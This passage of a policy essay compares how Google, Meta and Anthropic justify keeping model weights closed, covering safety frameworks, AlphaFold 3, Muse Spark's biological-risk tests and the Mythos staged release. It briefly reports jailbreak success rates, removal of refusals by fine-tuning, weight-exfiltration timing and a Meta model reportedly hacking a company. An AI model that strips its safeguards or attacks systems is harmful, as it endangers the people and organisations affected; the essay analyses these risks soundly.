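| Substantially speed up AI development | 3 | A thief could use it to build still more powerful models |
| Replace any team at Google that works on improving AI | 4 | A theft could be catastrophic |

The second row is hard to reconcile with the argument that developers must keep weights away from hostile states. Google expects that states might want a model with strong hacking skills, yet it recommends a level of security designed mainly to stop other attackers. Hassabis had already talked about keeping weights from rogue nations in an interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Demis Hassabis*. However, the recommended levels are minimums for the whole industry, and Google writes that its own security often exceeds them. Google also expects the levels to do little good unless every frontier developer adopts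 them. This is plausible because a thief needs only one copy of a dangerous model and can steal it from the least careful company.

The two higher levels may not apply yet. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research.

Google does not rule out publishing the weights of a model that has reached a critical level. Before Google releases a model that could be badly misused, safeguards must have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level, and the weights must be secure enough. Google can waive the security condition if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks".

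The safeguards condition still applies, and it would be hard for an open model to meet because users can remove the safeguards. Google would have to rely on the other considerations it lists, above all which comparable models are already public. Google reasons that if another company's model is as capable and less protected, releasing its own probably adds little risk. The framework would therefore allow Google to publish a dangerous model mainly on grounds of marginal risk.

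Google's policy sets no absolute limit, unlike OpenAI's implied rule for gpt-oss. It also gives no method for weighing benefits against risks and leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the higher security standard but criticises the policy's dependence on internal judgment with little external accountability.

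The framework is an even weaker explanation for keeping less dangerous Gemini models closed. If a model reaches none of the critical levels, Google deems its risk acceptable because it lacks the abilities needed to cause severe harm. Google reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had reached none of them. This doesn't prove that publishing the weights would have been safe, because an attacker might have made the model more capable by fine-tuning it. But Google's policy on severe risks didn't obviously require it to withhold the weights, and Google earned money from the model.

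### From bad actors to free riders

In February 2025 Hassabis still gave misuse as the reason for caution, as he had on the podcast, but he did not mention the one-year lag. At the AI Action Summit in Paris he told Axios that Google was a "huge proponent of open science and open source", and that publishing research clearly made progress faster. He worried about how to stop bad actors from using general-purpose technology for harm, a problem that would get worse as agents became more powerful (Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*).

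In January 2026 Demis Hassabis complained that others took from open research without giving anything back. The complaint seems to come from an interview he gave ahead of the World Economic Forum in Davos, reported in Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*. His reason here shifts from misuse to competition. A developer worried about misuse would sort research by how much harm it could do, while one worried about free riders would also hold back harmless work that a rival could profit from.

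The grievance has some basis. Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built GPT-4 on that design but refused to disclose even the model's size. If one company publishes and its rivals don't, the rivals get its ideas as well as their own. Each company then has a reason to stop publishing, although all of them might be better off if everyone continued.

Hassabis was talking about research, so his complaint does not directly explain why Gemini is closed. A company can publish papers while withholding weights, or do the reverse. But his reasoning applies more strongly to weights, because a rival could use them without having to train the model that a paper only describes.

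Semafor reported that a pullback in open research was among the things limiting how fast AI could advance, and Hassabis said in the interview that "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast". Combined with his remark to Axios that openness speeds progress up, this suggests a safety argument for secrecy unrelated to bad actors, which is that secrecy slows everyone down and leaves more time to prepare. That argument would also suit his interests as the head of a company with secrets to keep, but his worry about the pace appears to be more than a passing one. In June 2026 he described "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history and a race to the bottom among the leading laboratories, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026).

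### AlphaFold 3

Google has both commercial and safety reasons to withhold Gemini's weights, so it is hard to tell which matter more. The AlphaFold 3 case is more informative because Google changed its mind about who could have that model's weights.

AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which largely determine what proteins do in the body. In Hassabis and Manyika (2026), *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, Hassabis recalls that it learned from about 150,000 structures that biologists had worked out over decades with very expensive equipment. DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's code and weights in 2021 and allowed commercial use of the weights from January 2022. It also used AlphaFold 2 to predict the shapes of all 200 million proteins known to science and put the predictions in a free database. Hassabis said at Stanford that giving AlphaFold away was "obviously the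 right thing to do".

AlphaFold 3 can also predict how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and ligands (small molecules that include most drugs), which makes it far more useful for designing medicines. Google DeepMind developed it with Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, and also run by Hassabis. In January 2024, Isomorphic had signed deals worth up to about $3 billion in total with the drug makers Eli Lilly and Novartis.

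*Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper on 8 May 2024 without the code or the weights. The paper came with pseudocode, which describes the program but cannot be run. Researchers could use a free website for non-commercial work, at first limited to ten predictions a day. The site offered only a fixed list of common ligands, so researchers could not use it to test a new drug candidate.

Within days, scientists protested in an open letter to *Nature*, which more than 1,000 eventually signed. They objected that nobody could properly check or build on the results, and that *Nature*'s own policy required authors to make code available. Roland Dunbrack, one of the letter's organisers, had reviewed the paper for the journal and had asked to see the code but not received it.

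Google DeepMind was fairly open about the commercial reason. Pushmeet Kohli, its head of AI for science, told *Nature* that the company had to balance scientists' access against Isomorphic's ability to pursue drug discovery. The other reason was biosecurity, the fear that someone could use the model to help design a toxin or pathogen. DeepMind had consulted more than 50 experts about the model's risks and benefits. *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, listed biosecurity among the factors the journal weighs when it lets authors withhold code.

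Less than a week after publication, Kohli announced that DeepMind would release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months. It did so roughly on schedule, on 11 November 2024. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial purposes, but academics had to apply for the weights, and Google decided whom to approve. The terms forbade commercial use and the use of the model's predictions to train a competing model.

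These events weaken the biosecurity reason but do not refute it. In those few days in May, academics protested, but DeepMind announced nothing that suggested the model had become safer. If DeepMind had believed in early May that giving academics the weights was too dangerous, a letter from academics should not have changed its mind. It could have used the following months for more safety work, and checking each applicant would keep out some people with bad intentions. But access depends mainly on whether applicants mean to make money. A graduate student at a recognised university could get the weights, while a large drug company with its own biosecurity staff could not.

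The commercial reason explains those terms much better. Academics were seldom Isomorphic's competitors and DeepMind needed their goodwill, so it lifted the restriction for them, where it was worth least to Isomorphic. It kept the restriction on drug companies, which were competitors or potential customers. The ban on training rival models protected Isomorphic from anyone who might use academic access to build a substitute.

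In September 2024 the startup Chai Discovery published the weights of a model similar to AlphaFold 3, and within days of DeepMind's release a group at MIT published another, Boltz-1, free for commercial use. Once comparable weights were public, withholding the originals from companies could prevent very little misuse, but DeepMind kept the commercial ban. The ban had presumably lost some of its commercial value too, though a rival might still have preferred the original to a copy.

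In May 2024, biologists could have made a complaint about Google similar to Hassabis's about free riders, that it took from open research without giving enough back. AlphaFold could not have learned without the protein structures that biologists had spent decades working out and sharing publicly. Google had a decent answer, since it had given them 200 million predicted structures. But for AlphaFold 3 it had offered only ten predictions a day, and it offered the weights only after they complained.

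## Meta: from open weights to a closed frontier model

Meta was for several years the best-known American advocate of open weights. It launched its Llama models in February 2023 and let outside developers download and modify them. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended this policy in an essay.

Zuckerberg wrote that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue" the way it would for closed developers, because Meta did not depend on selling access to its models (quoted a year later in Fortune, 2025). Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* quotes two more of his arguments for open models. He expected AI to stay so competitive that giving away any one model would not give away a large advantage over the next best. He also thought open models would be safer, because if everyone had models of similar generations, governments and large institutions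 could use their greater computing power to keep bad actors in check.

These arguments hold only under certain conditions. Meta would have more to lose from releasing weights if it started selling access, or if even a short lead over rivals became valuable. The safety argument is stronger for hacking than for biology, because a defender with more computers can find and fix more software flaws but can't use them to stop someone from growing a pathogen.

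In July 2025 Zuckerberg published a letter about "personal superintelligence", meaning AI beyond human ability that works for individuals. He wrote that its benefits should be shared as broadly as possible, but that it would raise new safety concerns and Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", according to *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*. He did not name a particular danger in that passage, or a test that a model would have to pass.

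Meta's commercial position had changed shortly before the letter. Llama 4, released in April 2025, was widely seen as a dud. In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and made its co-founder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer. Wang and Zuckerberg then recruited researchers with pay packages that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). Zuckerberg's caution may have been sincere, but Meta was also about to spend far more on its models than before.

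### The closed release of Muse Spark

Wang's new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 but withheld its weights. People could use the model through Meta's assistant, and a few selected partners could try it through an API, which Kahn considered even more restrictive than the paid services of Meta's rivals. Meta said it hoped to open-source future versions. Zuckerberg wrote the same day that the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

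eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026) reported in August that Meta had declined to publish the weights because of safety concerns. The best evidence for such concerns is in Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April. Meta rates the risk of severe harm from a model as critical, high, or "moderate or lower". A model is high-risk if releasing it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping a small group with little skill make a known biological or chemical weapon. Meta could not rule this out for Muse Spark without safeguards, so it rated the model high-risk in chemistry and biology. It rated the risks from hacking and from loss of control over AI as moderate or lower. Muse Spark completed none of ten simulated cyberattacks that required moving through several computers.

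Muse Spark scored 49.7% on a test of practical virology problems, well above the experts' score. Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta had published a year earlier, scored 26.1%. This gave Meta some reason to treat the new model differently.

Meta and outside specialists also wrote 44 tasks about the steps at which a real chemical or biological attack would probably fail. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each task. If a model's answers earned at least half the points on average, Meta called them "possibly enabling". It ran the same tasks on three leading open-weight models, which it did not name. The table shows how many tasks each model passed by this standard. Model C refused some tasks, which Meta left out of the totals.

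| Type of task | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making and delivering chemical agents | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 13 |
| Obtaining, producing and releasing biological agents | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 4 of 14 |
| Planning and carrying out the attack | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 8 of 13 | 2 of 6 |

These results are fairly good evidence that Muse Spark was dangerous without its safeguards, but much weaker evidence that publishing it would have added danger, because anyone could already download model A, which did about as well. The comparison is flawed, however, because Meta used model A to grade every answer, including model A's own, which may have raised its score. There were also few tasks, and the models had no internet access or other tools, which might have helped some models more than others. On the virology test, the open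 model Kimi K2.5 scored 41.6%, eight points below Muse Spark.

Meta's safeguards were a better argument for keeping the model hosted. In a test of 501 biological requests, Meta's assistant refused 98% of the harmful ones, while Kimi K2.5 refused 21% and DeepSeek's R1 refused 13%. The assistant still refused more than 92% when Meta disguised the requests with five standard tricks. Muse Spark did worse on a general test of forbidden requests, run without the finished product's extra filters, where an attacking AI model that adapted over several turns succeeded 44.6% of the time. So the safeguards would probably have stopped a casual user more often than a persistent one.

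### What the tests left out

Meta did not test what an attacker could do by fine-tuning Muse Spark, because it assumed that users would not have the weights. OpenAI had run this kind of test on gpt-oss, and it is the most important test for a company deciding whether to publish weights. Meta's report therefore explains why the company thought a closed release was safe, but takes the decision to withhold the weights as given.

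Meta's own policy would have made an open release difficult anyway. Under the version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* in force that April, the company may release a high-risk model only once safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower. If Meta plans to publish the weights, it must assume that attackers can retrain the model, and it must train the model further to estimate how capable it could become. Such an attacker could probably remove the model's refusals. A high-risk rating also requires Meta to protect the weights more closely against theft.

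Model A's existence would not clearly have changed this. Meta counts an outcome as catastrophic only if people could not already cause it with existing tools other than general-purpose AI, so a rival's open model isn't part of the baseline. Unlike the marginal-risk condition implied by OpenAI's gpt-oss tests, Meta's baseline does not loosen whenever a rival publishes a better model, though Meta does evaluate comparable models for context.

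Meta thus had a reasonable safety case, based on absolute risk, for withholding Muse Spark in April. But the case would have been more convincing if Meta had tested the open release it was rejecting.

### Commercial explanations from observers

Others have given commercial explanations for the closed release. The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* said Meta was turning to proprietary models that it could charge people to use. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, linked Muse Spark's strengths to Meta's plans for its own products and reported that developers who had built on Llama were concerned. Osmani, a developer who hoped Meta would reconsider, thought competition, safety and regulation all pushed the company toward caution.

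Competition is a better explanation for Meta withholding Muse Spark's weights in April than revenue from selling access, since almost nobody outside Meta could buy access then. Meta said it had spent nine months rebuilding its methods and could now match Llama 4 Maverick's abilities with less than a tenth of the computing power. Publishing the weights would have given rivals a model made with those methods, just as Meta was using it to improve the assistant in its own apps.

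Revenue became a better explanation in July, when Meta offered Muse Spark 1.1 to outside developers through an API. Zuckerberg promoted it as part of a plan to deliver strong models "at very low cost", according to Fortune (2026). Meta was now selling access to its models, which he had said in 2024 set closed developers apart from Meta. Publishing the model's weights would put that income at risk, so Meta no longer had one of the reasons Zuckerberg had given for expecting it to stay open, that openness cost the company nothing. This does not prove that Meta closed Muse Spark for the money.

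### Zuckerberg's case against closed AI

In July 2026 Meta also signed the open letter on open weights. On 10 August Zuckerberg published an essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. Chan and Ortutay (2026) point out in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that this was days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company. Zuckerberg argued that the main danger from advanced AI is that a few companies, governments or AI systems will control it. He reasoned that one person with an AI that was superhuman at hacking could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to repair their systems and everyone would be safer. From this perspective, he said, the most dangerous scenario would be for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, however responsible their reasons sounded.

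The same day, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of Muse Spark. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta also promised to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks. Muse Spark 1.2 was then Meta's most advanced model on the market, according to Nolan's *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (2026). The model card for Muse Glimmer, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, rates its chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower, so publishing it while withholding a high-risk model is consistent with the concern about misuse.

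Zuckerberg's essay is harder to reconcile with Meta's safety report. He wrote that bad actors had been able to make harmful compounds for decades but had rarely caused serious problems, and that governments should focus on controlling physical materials because knowledge is harder to contain. He also said that laboratories should keep reducing the biological and chemical risks of their models, and that Meta should change course if harmful cases appeared. This view is defensible, but it requires much stronger evidence of danger than Meta did in April, when it restricted answers because it could not rule out that Muse Spark would help someone make a weapon. Waiting for harmful cases is also a poor policy for released weights, because Meta cannot recall them.

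His view of competition had also changed. In 2024 he had argued that giving a model away gave up little because rivals were close behind. Now he wrote that companies copy innovations within months and that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". He used this to oppose rules that would delay American releases. But if a two-month lead is that valuable, there is also a strong commercial reason to withhold the newest model's weights, since publishing them would give rivals the model immediately.

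Most of the essay is about access to AI in general, not just access to weights. Zuckerberg promised free or cheap AI agents for billions of people, a private mode in which even Meta could not see their data, and an auction to set the price of extra computing power. Meta can provide all of this with closed models. On weights, he promised only to "resume releasing some open source models soon", and gave no rule for choosing them. But he said that Meta's board, which he described as independent, would approve the safety criteria for releases and review each release against them, so that he would not be the only person deciding.

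Observers saw commercial and political motives here as well. Nolan suggested that Meta wanted to regain momentum after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic, reassure investors, and have an argument that could win support from users and the government. eWeek suggested that Meta was betting that widely used models would attract developers and help it shape standards. Fight for the Future (2026), a campaign group that has long opposed Meta's business model, called the essay's language self-serving but agreed with Zuckerberg about open source.

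### What had changed by October

Meta kept its promise on 15 October, about nine weeks after making it. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a model with 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time. Meta also advertised that the whole model would fit on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each, so determined amateurs would not need a data centre to run it.

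If the Muse Spark of April was too dangerous to publish, Meta needed some reason to think that Muse Spark Open was not.

**The model** had probably become more capable. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) argues that Muse Spark Open is most likely version 1.2 with extra safety training, which fits what Wang had said in August. The file name of the preview image for Meta's announcement also contains "1-2". Lambert estimated that the extra training had lowered the model's score on a general index of ability by only one point. Meta might still have made the model worse at biology, but the announcement does not mention trying to.

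**The safeguards** on the open version were stronger in one way and weaker in others. Meta gave it additional training to resist misuse without outside filters. That should help against people who download the model and simply ask it for help making a weapon, but much less against people who fine-tune it, as OpenAI found with gpt-oss. Downloaded copies also lack the monitoring that was part of Meta's protection in April. Meta recommended that developers add their own safeguards, but malicious users would not follow that advice.

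**The tests** could explain the change, but Meta had not published enough to show that they did. Its April rating was cautious, given because Meta could not rule out that the model would provide serious help with a weapon. Better tests might have ruled this out, even for a more capable model. In October Meta wrote that Muse Spark Open "met the thresholds our framework requires for release", and it promised a full evaluation report "soon". Meta did not say in the announcement whether the model scored below the high level, whether it thought the safeguards had brought the model there, or whether it had fine-tuned the model as an attacker would. The framework also has a new name, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. If Meta kept the April rules for open releases, it must have done such fine-tuning, and those results would be the most useful to see.

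**Rival models** had clearly improved. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and Lambert ranked both above Muse Spark Open in general ability. If their biological ability improved roughly in line with their general ability, the marginal risk of Meta's October release looks small. But Meta could have made an almost equally strong argument for publishing in April, when model A already did as well as Muse Spark on the biological tasks.

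Meta's range of models had also changed since April, when Muse Spark was its best. By the time Meta published Muse Spark Open, it had already released Muse Spark 1.3. It had also unveiled Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full a few days before, and kept both closed. Lambert judged these two similar to GPT-6 Astra on traditional benchmarks and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Muse Spark Open was therefore two steps behind Meta's best, although in August Meta had promised to open what was then its most advanced model on the market.

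Meta's licence also suggests that revenue mattered. Lambert reports that a company with more than $20 million in total monthly revenue needs a separate agreement to use Muse Spark Open in its products. This limit can stop a large cloud company from undercutting Meta without paying. Other developers of open models use such terms to get a share of the income when cloud companies sell access. The licence allows internal research and applications. Products must display "Built with Muse", and users must accept a list of forbidden uses.

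The licence is also hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's defence of distillation. In August he had written that it was important to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". According to Lambert, the licence's restrictions also apply to the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether developers can safely train other models on those outputs. Lambert expects many people to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only the worst violations.

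### Muse Wonder and the charge of opportunism

Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open does not mention Muse Wonder, although the contrast was obvious. The August essay does not explain why Muse Wonder is closed either, because "some" open models could mean almost any selection. Meta may well have good safety grounds. If Muse Spark was high-risk without safeguards, a much stronger model probably is too, and releasing Muse Wonder would be harder to defend on marginal risk because it is well ahead of Muse Spark Open. But Muse Wonder's weights would also be worth the most to a competitor, so keeping them closed is weak evidence of Meta's motive.

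A critic could say that Meta praises openness when it is behind and withholds its weights when it catches up. Meta's best reply is that it announced its policy before it had much to gain from it. In July 2025, when Meta's latest model was a failure, Zuckerberg warned that the company would not open everything. In April 2026 Meta said it hoped to open later versions of Muse Spark, and about six months later it released the weights of one. Meta stated that plan before the public argument over open weights in July 2026, so the plan was not a response to it.

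Meta could add that waiting made sense because publication is irreversible, and that stronger open models appeared in the meantime. It could also point out that it gave away something valuable. If Lambert is right, Muse Spark Open, unlike OpenAI's gpt-oss, is a lightly altered version of a model that its developer had sold.

This reply answers the accusation that Meta changed its story to suit the moment, but it explains less well how Meta chooses which weights to publish. Meta might publish a model once its tests show that the risk is acceptable, once other open models have overtaken the model, or once Meta has something better to sell. All three rules would have allowed the release of Muse Spark Open in October and kept Muse Wonder closed. Meta could make its position much clearer by publishing the promised evaluation of Muse Spark Open and stating the conditions under which it would release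 Muse Wonder's weights.

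## Claude Mythos and Astra: restricted access and protection of the weights

Meta's rules require it to guard the weights of a high-risk model more closely. Anthropic, which sells access to its Claude models and keeps their weights private, adopted a similar rule in September 2023, promising in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to strengthen its protections as its models became more dangerous. It was treating the theft of weights as a danger almost three years before the open letter of July 2026, so the letter can't have prompted this concern.

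### Which abilities trigger which protection

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025 named several capability thresholds. Anthropic had to apply a stricter AI Safety Level (ASL) when a model reached a threshold, or when the company could not show that the model was well below it. Each level has a deployment standard, meant to stop customers from misusing the model, and a security standard, meant to stop anyone from stealing the weights. The table gives the security standards.

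| What the model can do | Security standard for the weights |
|---|---|
| Significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 |
| Substantially help a moderately resourced state programme develop such weapons | ASL-4 (expected) |
| Fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher | ASL-3 |
| Dramatically speed up the rate at which AI models improve | At least ASL-4 |

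Hacking had no threshold of its own, although Anthropic promised to keep investigating it.

The rules covered storing a model as well as selling access to it, because a thief can steal a model that no customer has used. If Anthropic could not protect a dangerous model even with stopgap measures, it was supposed to delete the weights.

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model had reached the weapons threshold, though it had not established that it had. Its previous leading model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed this protection, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

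Anthropic had outlined non-binding plans for ASL-3 security in October 2024. Staff would get only temporary access to the weights, and would need a stated reason, a hardware key and a colleague's approval. Researchers would use tools that let them work with a model without reading its weights. The company would also sweep its offices for listening devices and plant fake weights to catch intruders.

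*Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic had also limited the data that could leave its systems by the time it applied the standard. The limit works because a leading model's weights are so large. If they take up two terabytes, a thief who can send out 10 gigabits a second needs about 27 minutes to copy them. If the company caps outgoing traffic at 10 megabits a second, the theft takes more than 18 days, and someone has a good chance of noticing.

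### The attackers ASL-3 left out

Anthropic designed ASL-3 to stop most thieves, including criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies and ordinary employees. It did not aim to stop state hacking programmes that target the company specifically, or about ten other groups with similar resources. It reasoned that a model at this threshold should not make such attackers much more dangerous. That is plausible for weapons, since a state with an advanced hacking programme can hire its own chemists and so has little use for help aimed at beginners.

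The standard also left out some insiders. In its version history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) records that the standard originally excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. On 14 May 2025, eight days before first applying the standard, the company widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic published the change and called it a minor revision. The change may have been realistic, but it made the company's own standard easier to meet.

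ASL-3 can be compared with the five security levels that Google also uses, which come from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). For that report, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff to a military takeover. It defined each level by the attackers that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
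| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations, of which they can run more than 100 a year |
| 5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority |

ASL-3 roughly matches the third level, except that it doesn't cover sophisticated insiders. This gap is considerable, because RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. The fifth level was still largely an aspiration in 2026, when *SL5 Standard for AI Security* presented the first revision of a detailed standard for it.

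Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, as *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* explains. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, including security goals, and reports that estimate the risk from all the models it has released. By May, when version 3.3 took effect, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, could ask for outside review of those reports.

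The new policy still has thresholds, including one for AI that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. But Anthropic now relies more on goals it sets for itself. This may be more honest than a fixed standard that the company has to amend shortly before a release, although it gives outsiders less to hold the company to.

### Why security is not a reason by itself

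RAND points out that guarding a copy of the weights is pointless once the model is public, so securing them makes sense only if the developer has another reason to withhold them. A developer that cites only the need to keep the weights secure hasn't explained why it withholds them.

Commercial value alone gives a company reason to protect its model weights. RAND cites estimates that OpenAI spent $78 million on training GPT-4 and Google nearly $200 million on Gemini Ultra, while someone with a stolen model could run it for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). But this is the same as the revenue reason, and it gives the public no reason to want the weights kept private.

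Misuse gives the public such a reason, and Anthropic's thresholds are meant to identify the models dangerous enough for it to apply. But Anthropic also withheld the weights of models it had placed below the thresholds, such as Sonnet 3.7, so something else must at least partly explain those decisions.

Rivalry between states can be another reason to withhold weights. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also estimated that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, in a passage that StanislavKrym quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). If someone stole the weights of the best American model, or its developer published them, that lead would disappear immediately, at least until the next model.

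But this argument requires RAND's fourth or fifth security level, and ASL-3 did not cover targeted attacks by states. Under that standard, Anthropic could reasonably say in 2025 that it was withholding weights from criminals, but not that it was keeping them from a determined Chinese intelligence agency.

Protecting the weights may not preserve the lead either. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that methods for building better models are scattered across code, documents and people's heads, and that a spy can learn some of them from a short conversation. Weights are easier to guard because they are a single large object.

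The best evidence that Anthropic takes weight theft seriously is a delay it announced in November 2026. Amodei wrote that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said that no incident had prompted this. Six weeks is a substantial part of Anthropic's lead to give up if rivals are only a few months behind. By delaying, Anthropic also admitted that the next generation needed better security than the company had at the time.

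### Mythos and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic attributed this to the model's general skill at programming and reasoning.

Within a few weeks, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tools had tested five million times. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined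 several flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine.

This is much better evidence of danger than OpenAI had for GPT-2. The flaws were real, and the software's maintainers had fixed these three by the time Anthropic described them. For many of the others, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code that reveals nothing about a flaw but lets the company prove later that it already knew the details.

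Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders under Project Glasswing. The eleven named partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic feared the model would make large-scale AI-driven attacks more likely that year. The company planned to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers had anything comparable.

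The partners used the model through Anthropic's own service or those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Giving each partner a copy of the weights would have been much riskier. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently. It cited Meta's first Llama model, which Meta had shared with approved researchers.

By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws, according to *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). People could no longer check, report and fix flaws as fast as the model found them. This is a problem for the claim that open models help attackers and defenders equally, because an attacker needs only one flaw that works, while defenders have to write a fix and get everyone to install it. If Anthropic had published the weights in April, attackers could have immediately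 started using the model to find the same unfixed flaws.

### How access widened

On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, covering industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such abilities eventually. It said it wanted safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse before making the abilities generally available, but had not yet built them and knew of no other developer that had.

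About a week later, Anthropic released a model of this class to everyone. *New Anthropic Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All* (Poireault, 2026) describes two versions. Claude Fable 5 had extra safeguards and was open to the public, while access to Claude Mythos 5 remained restricted. It is hard to see how Anthropic could have developed the missing safeguards in a week. It had said that making safeguards both strong and precise was a major challenge. It may have meant that it lacked safeguards precise enough to allow legitimate security work, and then settled for cruder ones that also blocked some of that work.

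A US export order interrupted access to both models that month, but access later began to widen again. In October Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals, who could apply for the one that suited their work, and moved the Glasswing members into one of them. In November it offered Mythos 5.2 to verified security teams in the US public sector (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities*, 2026).

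Anthropic has therefore kept to staged access better than a sceptic might have expected in April. It named a condition for the next step, and within eight months it went from giving about 50 organisations access to offering a public version and an open application process. In June it also gave a rough date by which its restrictions would matter less, saying it expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months and warning that they might release them without safeguards.

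None of these steps involved the weights, and Anthropic has named no condition for publishing them. It has a strong reason not to publish those of its current models. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Publishing Fable's weights would amount to publishing Mythos, because people could switch off or train away the safeguards that separate the two. Selling access to Fable is therefore reasonably safe, even though publishing its weights would not be.

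In his November essay, Amodei also announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that look for dangerous requests and answers. He said the classifiers did not yet meet the standard that more capable models required. Anthropic had also delayed full use of one frontier model by its own staff while it strengthened its monitoring. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes both statements but describes the six weeks as a delay to a release. In Amodei's account, the six weeks applied to training the next model, and the pause in releases had no fixed end.

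The pause supports Anthropic's claim that it is worried about misuse, because Anthropic applied it to the hosted service as well as the weights. A company that cited misuse only to justify withholding weights would have kept selling access. But Anthropic did not say how good the classifiers must become, so outsiders can't tell whether it ends the pause because the classifiers are good enough or because a rival has released something better.

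### Who gets to defend themselves

A company that decides who may use Mythos also decides whose software gets checked first. All eleven partners named in April were American, and most were very large. A regional hospital or a small software company in Kenya needed just as much to find the flaws in its software but had no way to get the model. Some of the partners also compete with companies that were left out.

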